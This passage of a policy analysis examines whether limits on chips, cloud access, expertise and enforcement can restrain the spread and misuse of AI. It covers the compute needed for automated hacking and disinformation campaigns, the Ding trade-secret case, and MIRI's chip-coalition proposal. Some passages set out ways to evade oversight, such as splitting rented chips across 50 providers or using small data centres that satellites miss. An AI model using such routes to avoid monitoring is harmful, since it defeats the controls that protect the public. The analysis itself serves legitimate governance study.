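A single attack on a computer network also takes little computing power. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks. Most of these would probably be text that the model was processing again. If the proportions matched Nvidia's agent test, a model using all 100 million tokens would write about 620,000 of them over about 1,550 steps, which would take about three hours at 56 tokens a second. One server running 12 sessions at once could make around 90 such attempts a day, though time spent waiting for other programs would change that number.

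Some campaigns that sound large need little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an automated disinformation campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit referendum. At 100 tokens a post, 100,000 posts come to 10 million tokens. An H200 server running 43 sessions at 24 tokens a second each would generate them in under three hours.

Mass surveillance, by contrast, could take thousands of chips. A government that wanted a trillion-weight model to read 5,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would have to process 500 billion tokens a day. At SemiAnalysis' rate of 1,059 tokens a second per chip, which mostly counts text the model reads, that would keep about 5,500 H200s busy. Puri, a researcher at RAND, accepts that limits on computing power help against surveillance and swarms of automated drones, threats whose severity grows with scale.

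| Use of a trillion-weight model | H200 servers, by the estimates above |
|---|---|
| One simulated network attack | One-twelfth of a server for about three hours |
| 100,000 social media posts | One server for under three hours |
| 10,000 software agents working at once | About 830 servers, continuously |
| Reading the daily messages of 100 million people | About 680 servers, continuously |

An attacker with few chips can also run a large campaign slowly. A gang could attempt 10,000 break-ins in about four months with one server or 11 days with ten. The limit on chips would give defenders more time to notice the early attacks and fix the flaws, but it would not prevent the campaign.

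Limited computing power would still let a rival state run many agents, but fewer than the United States could. At 1.5 sessions per chip, China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents could run 3 million agents if they did nothing else, so nobody could keep China from running 10,000. The United States has about seven times as much computing power and could run correspondingly more agents for research, hacking or defence. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that such an advantage compounds, because agents increasingly help to develop the next models.

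Chinese companies have already run short of chips for inference. After releasing GLM 4.7 in December 2025, Zhipu had to cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the previous daily number, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. The same article reports frequent service problems at DeepSeek. Lennart Heim had suggested in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that export controls might affect the use of Chinese models more than their training.

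However, controls that focus on arithmetic speed may miss much of this capacity. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server of H20s, the slower chips Nvidia designed for China, could still generate 5,700 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1.

### Longer reasoning and teams of agents

A model can use extra computation in two ways. It can work for longer on one attempt, which lets it test its work and recover from mistakes. Or several copies can attempt the task separately, with a person or program choosing the best result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much larger token budgets help:

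- On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.
- On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14.
- On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

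Extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running a program. Planning a biological attack provides much less of that feedback, so extra tokens may help less there, although AISI did not test this.

Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5 points, and the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

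The tests were still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI's comparison of open and closed models reported that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on developers' advertised prices, which may not match the cost of running the models.

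An attacker also has to pay for failures. The security firm Irregular therefore recommends dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated corporate attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $1,000 at $46 each, the cost per attempt for GLM-5.2. The real cost could be much higher, because one success in ten is too little data to estimate the rate reliably and the attempts may tend to fail at the same step.

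Longer tasks need far more computation. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. At the average price per token in the Opus 4.6 attack tests, a billion tokens would cost about $850. A project that would take an expert several months might therefore cost tens of thousands of dollars, if the model could complete it. That might deter an individual but not a well-funded group. The cost becomes a serious obstacle when someone wants to run hundreds of such projects.

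Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many tasks at once. This helps whoever has the most chips. But someone with a weaker model can also use more inference to catch up on a small number of tasks. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, until the gains level off. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports a case in which repeatedly combining a model's own attempts brought a Qwen model with 4 billion weights level with OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. More inference per task therefore makes mass misuse harder but may make a single dangerous use easier.

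### Cheaper tokens

The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model comparable to GPT-4 fell to about one-sixtieth of its starting level in 45 months, or by roughly two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that costs $13 million today would cost about $1.4 million in two years and $480,000 in three.

Part of the saving comes from better software. In Nvidia's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack*, four improvements to how 24 chips shared their work roughly tripled the output of Kimi K2.5 without new hardware. In another technique, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. This raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second in vLLM's test. Much of this software is free, so a small group can benefit from it almost as soon as a large company.

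Newer chips also make models cheaper to run. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* found that a B200 delivered up to 2.95 times as much performance per dollar as an H200, partly because the B200 handles 4-bit numbers more efficiently.

The price of running a model does not always fall. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase by an open-weight developer in Mozilla's records. H100 rental prices have also risen. A chip shortage can therefore temporarily restore some of the limit that computing power places on who can run a model, but it also affects legitimate users.

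### Smaller models and consumer hardware

A consumer graphics card typically has up to 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026) lists a compressed Qwen model with 35 billion weights that takes up 20.9 gigabytes and runs on a 24-gigabyte card or a Mac with 32 gigabytes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that developers now publish such compressed versions themselves, with instructions for running them at home.

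These models are much weaker than the best ones. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on one GPU scored 23 points below it. Only three points separated the best open-weight model from the best closed one. Mozilla's single GPU may be a data-centre chip with more memory than a gaming card, in which case the gap for home users is larger.

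The computing power needed to run a model with a given ability falls over time. Puri collected the test scores of more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. That score is modest, since the best model in the data reached 52%, and the trend might be slower for harder skills. Developers may also have trained small models to do well on the tests.

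The memory formula gives a rough estimate of how long a new frontier ability would take to reach a gaming card. A trillion-weight model needs 500 gigabytes, about 21 times as much as a 24-gigabyte card holds. If the model size needed for the same abilities fell tenfold a year, an equally able model would fit on the card after about 16 months. If the size fell threefold a year, as prices have, it would take about 33 months. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by some months, so the total delay might be roughly one and a half to three and a half years. The estimate leaves out working memory, and some abilities may depend on factual knowledge that a small model has no room to store.

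Many harmful uses require far less computing power than frontier models do. Puri broke real cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes into the text, images and audio each required, and measured how much computation small models needed to produce them. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all the campaigns. Ten V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri says they cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

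The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for fraud and propaganda, though Puri admits this is not fully proven. One experiment it cites offers some support, since an open model with 7 billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The study does not test whether a small model could carry out an advanced cyberattack or help make a pathogen.

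Lowering the legal limits on computing power would not solve the problem, because it would stop laboratories and businesses before it stopped the harmful campaigns. Puri also measured ordinary uses, including protein research, call transcription and spam detection, and found that each needed more computation than any of the campaigns.

### What cloud companies can check

People who cannot buy a server can rent one, which gives cloud companies a chance to refuse dangerous customers. A company that hosts the model and sells access to it can screen requests, just as a closed model's developer can. If the customer instead rents only the chips and loads a downloaded model, the company can see who pays, how many chips they use and how much data goes in and out, but normally not what the customer asks the model.

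Checks are easier for training than for inference. A company that wants to train a frontier model rents thousands of chips for months, so it is practical for the provider to investigate it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that inference customers are far more numerous and that many send small requests automatically. An attacker can also spread requests over many false identities. To tell a hacker from a programmer, a provider would have to know what the chips were doing, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes as more intrusive than checking for large training runs. Honest customers who rent chips to keep medical or commercial data private would have good reason to object.

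Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses, but none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium skill. They are mostly one author's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings also cover only commercial providers, so little can be concluded from them about people who run a model on their own machines.

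A large operation is easier to notice than a small one, but it can be split up. Chips in a training run usually sit together because they have to exchange data constantly, whereas agents attacking different targets barely need to communicate. Someone who wanted 10,000 agents could rent about 130 H200s from each of 50 providers, paying each provider roughly $260,000 a month, and look like 50 ordinary start-ups. Providers would have to compare their customers' owners and payment details with one another to detect this.

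American law does not yet require much of this. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies applies only above about 760 H100s. By Nvidia's figures for the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed, 760 chips could run about 1,100 agents. The rule depends on who owns the customer, so providers have no reason under it to ask what a European or American customer does with eight chips.

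Even a strict American law would leave a lot of hardware beyond its reach. If the five biggest American owners hold 71% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, other owners, some of them also American, have about 5.8 million. An operation with 10,000 agents would need only about 0.1% of that. Hosts can also be small. Umans runs Kimi K3 without a partnership with Moonshot, and vLLM's partners for the model range from Alibaba Cloud to the American firms DigitalOcean and Modal. Governments could still make it hard to rent tens of thousands of chips anonymously if the main hosting countries cooperated, but a customer who wanted one server would need only one provider that didn't vet its customers.

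## Researchers and know-how as a limit

Running a downloaded model takes modest technical skill, but training a frontier model takes a large, experienced team. Some of what the team knows is in published papers, which no government can take back. Some consists of secret methods, such as a recipe for mixing training data, which an employee could write down and give to a competitor. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practising and working together. For example, an engineer who can tell from a few odd numbers that a training run is about to fail may be unable to explain how they know.

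### What bomb designers could not write down

The idea that tacit knowledge can limit the spread of a technology owes much to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The two sociologists interviewed American nuclear weapons designers and examined how countries had built their first bombs.

The founders of the Los Alamos laboratory badly underestimated the work. The first plan, from 1942, called for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Physicists already understood the basic idea of the bomb, but the staff still had to learn how to mould plutonium, cast high explosives without cracks or bubbles, and detonate them at every point almost simultaneously.

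In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, attribute the delay partly to skills that Soviet engineers had to develop themselves. They acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was also a huge task, so missing know-how doesn't account for all four years.

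Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to building a crude nuclear weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build one fairly quickly. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes how an American weapons laboratory in the 1960s asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design but did not have to build it.

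AI developers can learn from mistakes much more cheaply than bomb designers could. Bomb designers could fully test their calculations only with a nuclear explosion, but a small AI experiment may take a few hours on rented chips, and anyone with the code can repeat it. Tacit knowledge probably matters most in frontier training runs, which take months and tens of thousands of chips. Methods that worked in small tests can fail at that scale, and a newcomer can't afford many failed runs.

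### How long AI secrets last

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published the weights and an account of how it had trained the model, which anyone could read. The secret lasted longer than four months, since OpenAI must have had a working method before September.

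Epoch AI suggests that such breakthroughs spread partly through a "four minute mile" effect. Once one company shows that something is possible, others are willing to put a lot of effort into reproducing it. OpenAI could hide how it trained o1, but could not sell the model without revealing that the approach worked. The academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in seven months also had limited public information.

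A method can stay secret after it has stopped giving its owner an advantage. OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret long after other developers had trained models as good. In August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched it in some hacking tests. Zhipu may have reached that ability without learning Anthropic's methods.

These cases may make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because outsiders hear only about methods that someone copied or disclosed. If a company used a new method only in unreleased models, competitors would have nothing to study and no proof that the idea worked.

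Epoch AI lists three ways that methods spread: researchers gossip, they change employers, and competitors reconstruct the method from public information. Restrictions on employees can affect the first two but can do little to stop competitors from reconstructing a method.

### Where leading researchers train and work

The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of each person's first degree as a measure of origin. In its first count, based on 2019 data, 53% of top-tier researchers worked outside that country (MacroPolo, 2020). The share fell to 42% in a second count, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, a secondary summary that gives the 2019 figure as 55%.

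The United States remained the top destination for top-tier AI researchers. People of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of those at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. *China and U.S. in Battle for AI Tech Talent* reports that nearly half of the world's top researchers came from China, by a 2023 count, and that more of them were choosing to work there. Both counts miss people at closed developers who do not publish their work.

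The best recent data cover a single company, DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution.

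Foreign experience may matter more at the core of the team. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers, although some of the others may have incomplete records. The 80 researchers with American experience were also the most cited group. But many stays in the US were short. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, an earlier version of the study from April 2025, found that 63% of those with US ties had spent just one year there.

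Epoch AI writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay, and thinks pay is part of the reason. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Johnston and Zegart conclude that America has trouble keeping the people it trains, because 70.3% of the researchers in their sample who had moved between countries ended up in China. Their data can't support that conclusion, because the sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. It would leave out someone who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford and then joined OpenAI.

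Their other conclusion is much better supported. China can now assemble a near-frontier team with many members who have never trained abroad, and American visa and employment rules cannot directly restrict those people.

### Prosecuting people who take secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Ding told investors that the new company could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

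Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

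Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

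The Ding case shows that prosecutors can punish an insider who leaves a trail of copied files, but the process was very slow. Ding remained free for 22 months after the first theft and was sentenced more than four years after it, whereas OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted four months. Prosecution therefore works mainly by deterring others, and a sentence of less than a year may not deter someone who expects to make a fortune.

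Trade-secret law is weaker against people who take only what they remember. An employee may not give a new employer a confidential recipe, but may use general skill and experience there. The two are hard to separate in practice. A researcher who says "don't bother with that approach" might save a competitor months of experiments and leave no evidence.

### Restricting where people can work

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set period after leaving. A one-year ban would outlast a secret that competitors can work out in four to seven months. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, does not enforce most of these clauses. Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. A clause that is valid at home may be hard to enforce against someone who moves abroad.

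Governments can also use visas to keep foreigners from learning sensitive methods in person at their laboratories. Besides applying the deemed-export rule, the United States has raised the fee for an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers, to $100,000, according to the EA Crux Project's summary. Visa rules can't take back what people have already learned, and they may lead people who would otherwise have stayed in America to work for a rival country.

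China is trying to stop its experts from leaving. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States. Controls tightened at DeepSeek in early 2026 and then spread to other private firms, where some researchers had to hand their passports to their employers (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). By May some staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and elsewhere needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority.

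In September the Chinese government extended the approval requirement to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Under new exit rules that took effect the same month, China can bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger industrial or technological security. A political scientist quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warns that the rules give officials a "wide remit".

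A country that controls its borders can enforce travel restrictions on AI experts at home far more easily than it can track copied files. These restrictions are well suited to protecting tacit knowledge, because an expert who cannot travel cannot easily join a foreign team. They do not stop the spread of methods and weights that Chinese companies publish. They may also backfire. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

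### The cost of excluding foreign staff

Controls on people are especially awkward for the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite MacroPolo's finding that more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working there trained abroad, and say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born. If the government excluded those people, American companies would immediately lose much of their workforce, and a competitor might gain some of it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic briefly barred the company's foreign employees from its best models. In a Hoover Institution summary of their work, Zegart and Johnston warn that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed up China's own training of researchers.

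A narrower rule would do less damage. A company could limit its most valuable secrets to a small group of carefully vetted employees, whatever their nationality. Ding's case suggests this would be worthwhile, since one engineer copied thousands of pages over almost a year. However, it would slow research, because people outside the group may repeat failed experiments or miss a useful idea.

Expertise still seems to keep small groups from building frontier models, as supporters of nonproliferation can reply. DeepSeek's papers have 356 authors, and a terrorist group could hardly recruit even a tenth as many people with the right skills, let alone supply them with chips. But small groups lack these people whether or not America admits foreign researchers, so this is a weak argument for excluding foreign researchers.

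Some dangerous work takes far fewer people than training a frontier model. A few competent engineers can fine-tune an open-weight model or remove its safeguards, and the AlphaFold 2 case suggests that a small team can build a specialised biological tool. A shortage of expertise therefore protects best against groups that want to train a frontier model from scratch, which chip costs also hinder most.

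### Whether AI can replace the missing experts

AI agents can already do much of the programming that a small team would otherwise need to hire someone for. By METR's measurements, even an open-weight model can probably succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about seven hours. A group could use a downloaded model to set up a cluster, prepare data and find out why a run failed.

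AI research also suits agents in one respect, because an agent can test an idea about training with a small experiment. It is harder to check whether the idea will work in a run a thousand times larger, or whether the question was worth asking. Task-length scores barely measure that kind of judgement, because the tests give the model a well-defined job.

In April 2026 Epoch AI described the effect of AI on leading companies' own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected it to grow within a few years. If that effect grows, the gap between leaders and followers could widen even if their shares of computing power stay the same, because the leaders have better models and can run more copies of them. A follower with plenty of capable agents would still need chips to run the agents' experiments.

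AI therefore seems to be making routine engineering skill less scarce for everyone, and research judgement less scarce mainly for those who already have the most computing power. It could also change how tacit knowledge spreads, because a company that trains agents on records of its researchers' work may transfer some of their judgement into the model's weights. A competitor that once had to hire people for that judgement could then get it by stealing or distilling the model, which a travel ban would not prevent.

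## What makes a control regime hold

Controls on chips, weights, access and expertise get harder to enforce as it becomes cheaper to match a model's capabilities. How long they last depends partly on how quickly enforcement costs rise.

### When enforcement outgrows its budget

Sytsma (2026) models this problem for RAND in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. In the model, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and their number further exceeds what the regime is prepared to tolerate. Governments have to hold back the excess, and if doing so takes more than they can sustain, the regime fails, even if nobody has relaxed a rule. Failure isn't inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence most of them.

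Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability costs $100 million to reproduce at first and that the cost falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, which is close to what the cost formula gives when *a* is 3. Five groups that a government wants to exclude would pay $100 million, and the number of groups willing to pay doubles each year as the price falls. The government could pay investigators to watch every group, at $20 million a year per group. Or it could inspect every factory that makes advanced chips, at $500 million a year regardless of the number of groups.

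| Year | Cost of the capability | Groups willing to pay | Cost of watching every group | Cost of inspecting factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | $100 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $25 million | 10 | $200 million | $500 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | 20 | $400 million | $500 million |
| 3 | $1.6 million | 40 | $800 million | $500 million |
| 4 | $390,000 | 80 | $1.6 billion | $500 million |
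| 5 | $98,000 | 160 | $3.2 billion | $500 million |

With $1 billion a year, the government can afford to watch every group for about three years and four months. An export control that quadrupled the price for these groups would extend that period by one year, while cutting the cost of watching each group to $5 million would extend it by two. Sytsma similarly concludes that tools such as export controls work for a limited time, which governments can extend by investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

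Factory inspections stay affordable in this example but stop working, because the groups could use chips that left the factory years earlier. By year five, $98,000 would rent about 50 H100s for a month at recent prices. Controls on new chips are useful only while a capability requires more chips than a group can get elsewhere.

Sytsma recommends using the time to protect the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with AI, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a biological attack, which also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order could screen requests. Hacking offers fewer opportunities for such controls, because an attacker may need little more than a computer and a poorly defended target.

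The number of holders doesn't always grow gradually, as it does in the table. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can get them on the same day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of how withholding weights affects different actors, leaves out such common shocks and acknowledges this as a limitation. It suggests that later work treat leaks, theft, independent development and foreign release as separate routes, each with its own rate. If the routes are independent and their rates stay constant, then:

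average wait = 1 / (sum of the rates)

Suppose a company would wait an average of 5 months for a comparable open-weight model, 18 months until it could train its own, and 10 years for a leak or theft. With all three routes open, its average wait for whichever comes first is 3.8 months. Preventing every leak and theft would add about four days to that wait, while preventing open release would extend it to nearly 16 months.

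### Nuclear weapons and encryption

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although the basic knowledge spread early and even North Korea and Pakistan managed to build them. Carl Robichaud, who runs a nuclear weapons programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, describes in Asterisk how the number stayed low. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from specialised plants that inspectors can watch. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of items to sell only under international safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect allies that gave up nuclear ambitions. Countries that pursued weapons anyway risked sanctions or, as happened to Iraq and Syria, Israeli air strikes.

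In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. After 1974 only three more countries acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Robichaud thinks so few countries built a bomb mainly because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it.

Inspections alone could not have achieved this. Under the basic rules, a country declares which sites and materials inspectors may examine. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only in the early 1990s, and Robichaud judges that a patient and careful cheater would probably succeed. The system has lasted despite imperfect detection because few governments have tried to cheat.

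The American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s failed. The government restricted exports of strong encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it to hide their communications. It also opened a criminal investigation of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, whose free program PGP had spread abroad over the internet. Anyone with a copy could make another, and companies in other countries could write their own software because the mathematics was public. Supporters of PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export for others to scan.

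In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, before there was a final decision. Kapoor and Narayanan note that encryption later became essential to online banking and shopping.

AI resembles both cases, depending on what a government tries to control.

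| | Training a frontier model | Copying weights | Running many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | None | Thousands of chips |
| Suppliers | A few chipmakers | Anyone with a copy | A few large cloud companies and many small ones |
| Visibility | High for large sites | Almost none | High for large sites, but operators can split the work |
| Change over time | Matching an old model takes fewer chips each year | Copies last indefinitely | The same work takes fewer chips each year |
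| Closer precedent | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Somewhere in between |

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers can copy weights instantly and train models in secret. The claim is right about weights but too pessimistic about frontier training, which requires a site that satellites can see.

Even frontier training differs from bomb-making in two ways. As Toner's comparison suggests, a bomb doesn't need less uranium every year. According to the secret forecast behind Kennedy's warning, nuclear weapons would spread faster if their cost fell by a factor of two to five, and the cost of matching an AI model falls by about that much each year. AI is also useful to almost everyone, as encryption was. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that leading in AI brings prestige, while developing chemical or biological weapons brings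 disgrace. A nonproliferation policy therefore cannot rely on most countries deciding they don't want advanced AI, though they might reject some particular dangerous use.

### A coalition that controls chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted one of the most detailed plans for enforcement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose is to stop anyone, including its own members, from building AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The main rules are:

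- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored site.
- The coalition tracks new chips from the factory and searches for existing ones.
- Members ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify.

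The 16-chip limit supports the limit on training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

The agreement would let people keep using existing models, so it would not withdraw capabilities that have already spread. It would also permit many dangerous projects that need little compute. Training a model the size of AlphaFold, at 10^20 operations, would take 16 H100s about four hours and need no approval. A developer could also fine-tune a model the size of R1 on a million answers from a stronger model with about 5.6 × 10^21 operations, just over half the monitoring threshold. The agreement is therefore much better suited to holding back frontier AI development than to keeping a specialised tool from terrorists.

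The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the plan could work even if some countries did not join. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, countries outside the coalition would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips. The coalition would refuse to sell them chips or manufacturing equipment, and would check that nobody was using its machines to train models for them. It would also forbid its members' citizens to fund, teach or work for banned projects anywhere. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

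Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and perhaps sanctions. If a country seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to cyberattacks on the project and then to seizing or destroying the hardware. A member that left would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters over 12 months, and would face the same measures if it later started a prohibited project.

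This argument is strong for new chips but weaker for existing ones. Since 2022 about 82% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and China. If that share applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, other countries have about 3.6 million, and a frontier run on 100,000 chips would use less than 3% of them. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips have to join. "Not every country" therefore means that the coalition could do without countries that have few chips, but it would still need Japan and the Gulf states if they host large clusters.

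Waiting for outsiders' chips to wear out would work only if algorithms stopped improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, outsiders' ability to match any particular model would keep growing unless they lost more than two-thirds of their chips every year. The 16-chip limit would also weaken, because after three years less than one H100 could do what 16 can do today. With a tenfold annual fall, that would take a little over a year.

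For this reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could try to monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. But a single researcher with a good idea needs no large building or unusual supply of electricity. The MIRI team concedes that even a few leading researchers could greatly help a country outside the coalition by moving there. The plan therefore depends on controlling knowledge, which is much harder than controlling chips.

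### What inspectors could find

A coalition would have to track new chips, monitor declared sites and find hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposals for AI agreements and ask when each task becomes impossible as the sites get smaller. They conclude that finding hidden sites becomes impossible first. They expect tracking and monitoring to remain technically possible, because few companies make the chips and inspectors can switch off a known site if nothing else works.

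In one test of satellite detection, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. About 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts. Much of the difference in detection is due to cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account with the time each site would take to reach MIRI's training limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

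| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might notice | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months |

A secret project could therefore exceed MIRI's limit in a month at a site that current satellite methods would probably miss. A limit of 10^26 operations would be easier to enforce, because reaching it would take 1,000 chips almost eight years, or 100,000 chips 29 days. But a higher limit would also allow more capable models, and better algorithms would make the models it permits more capable every year.

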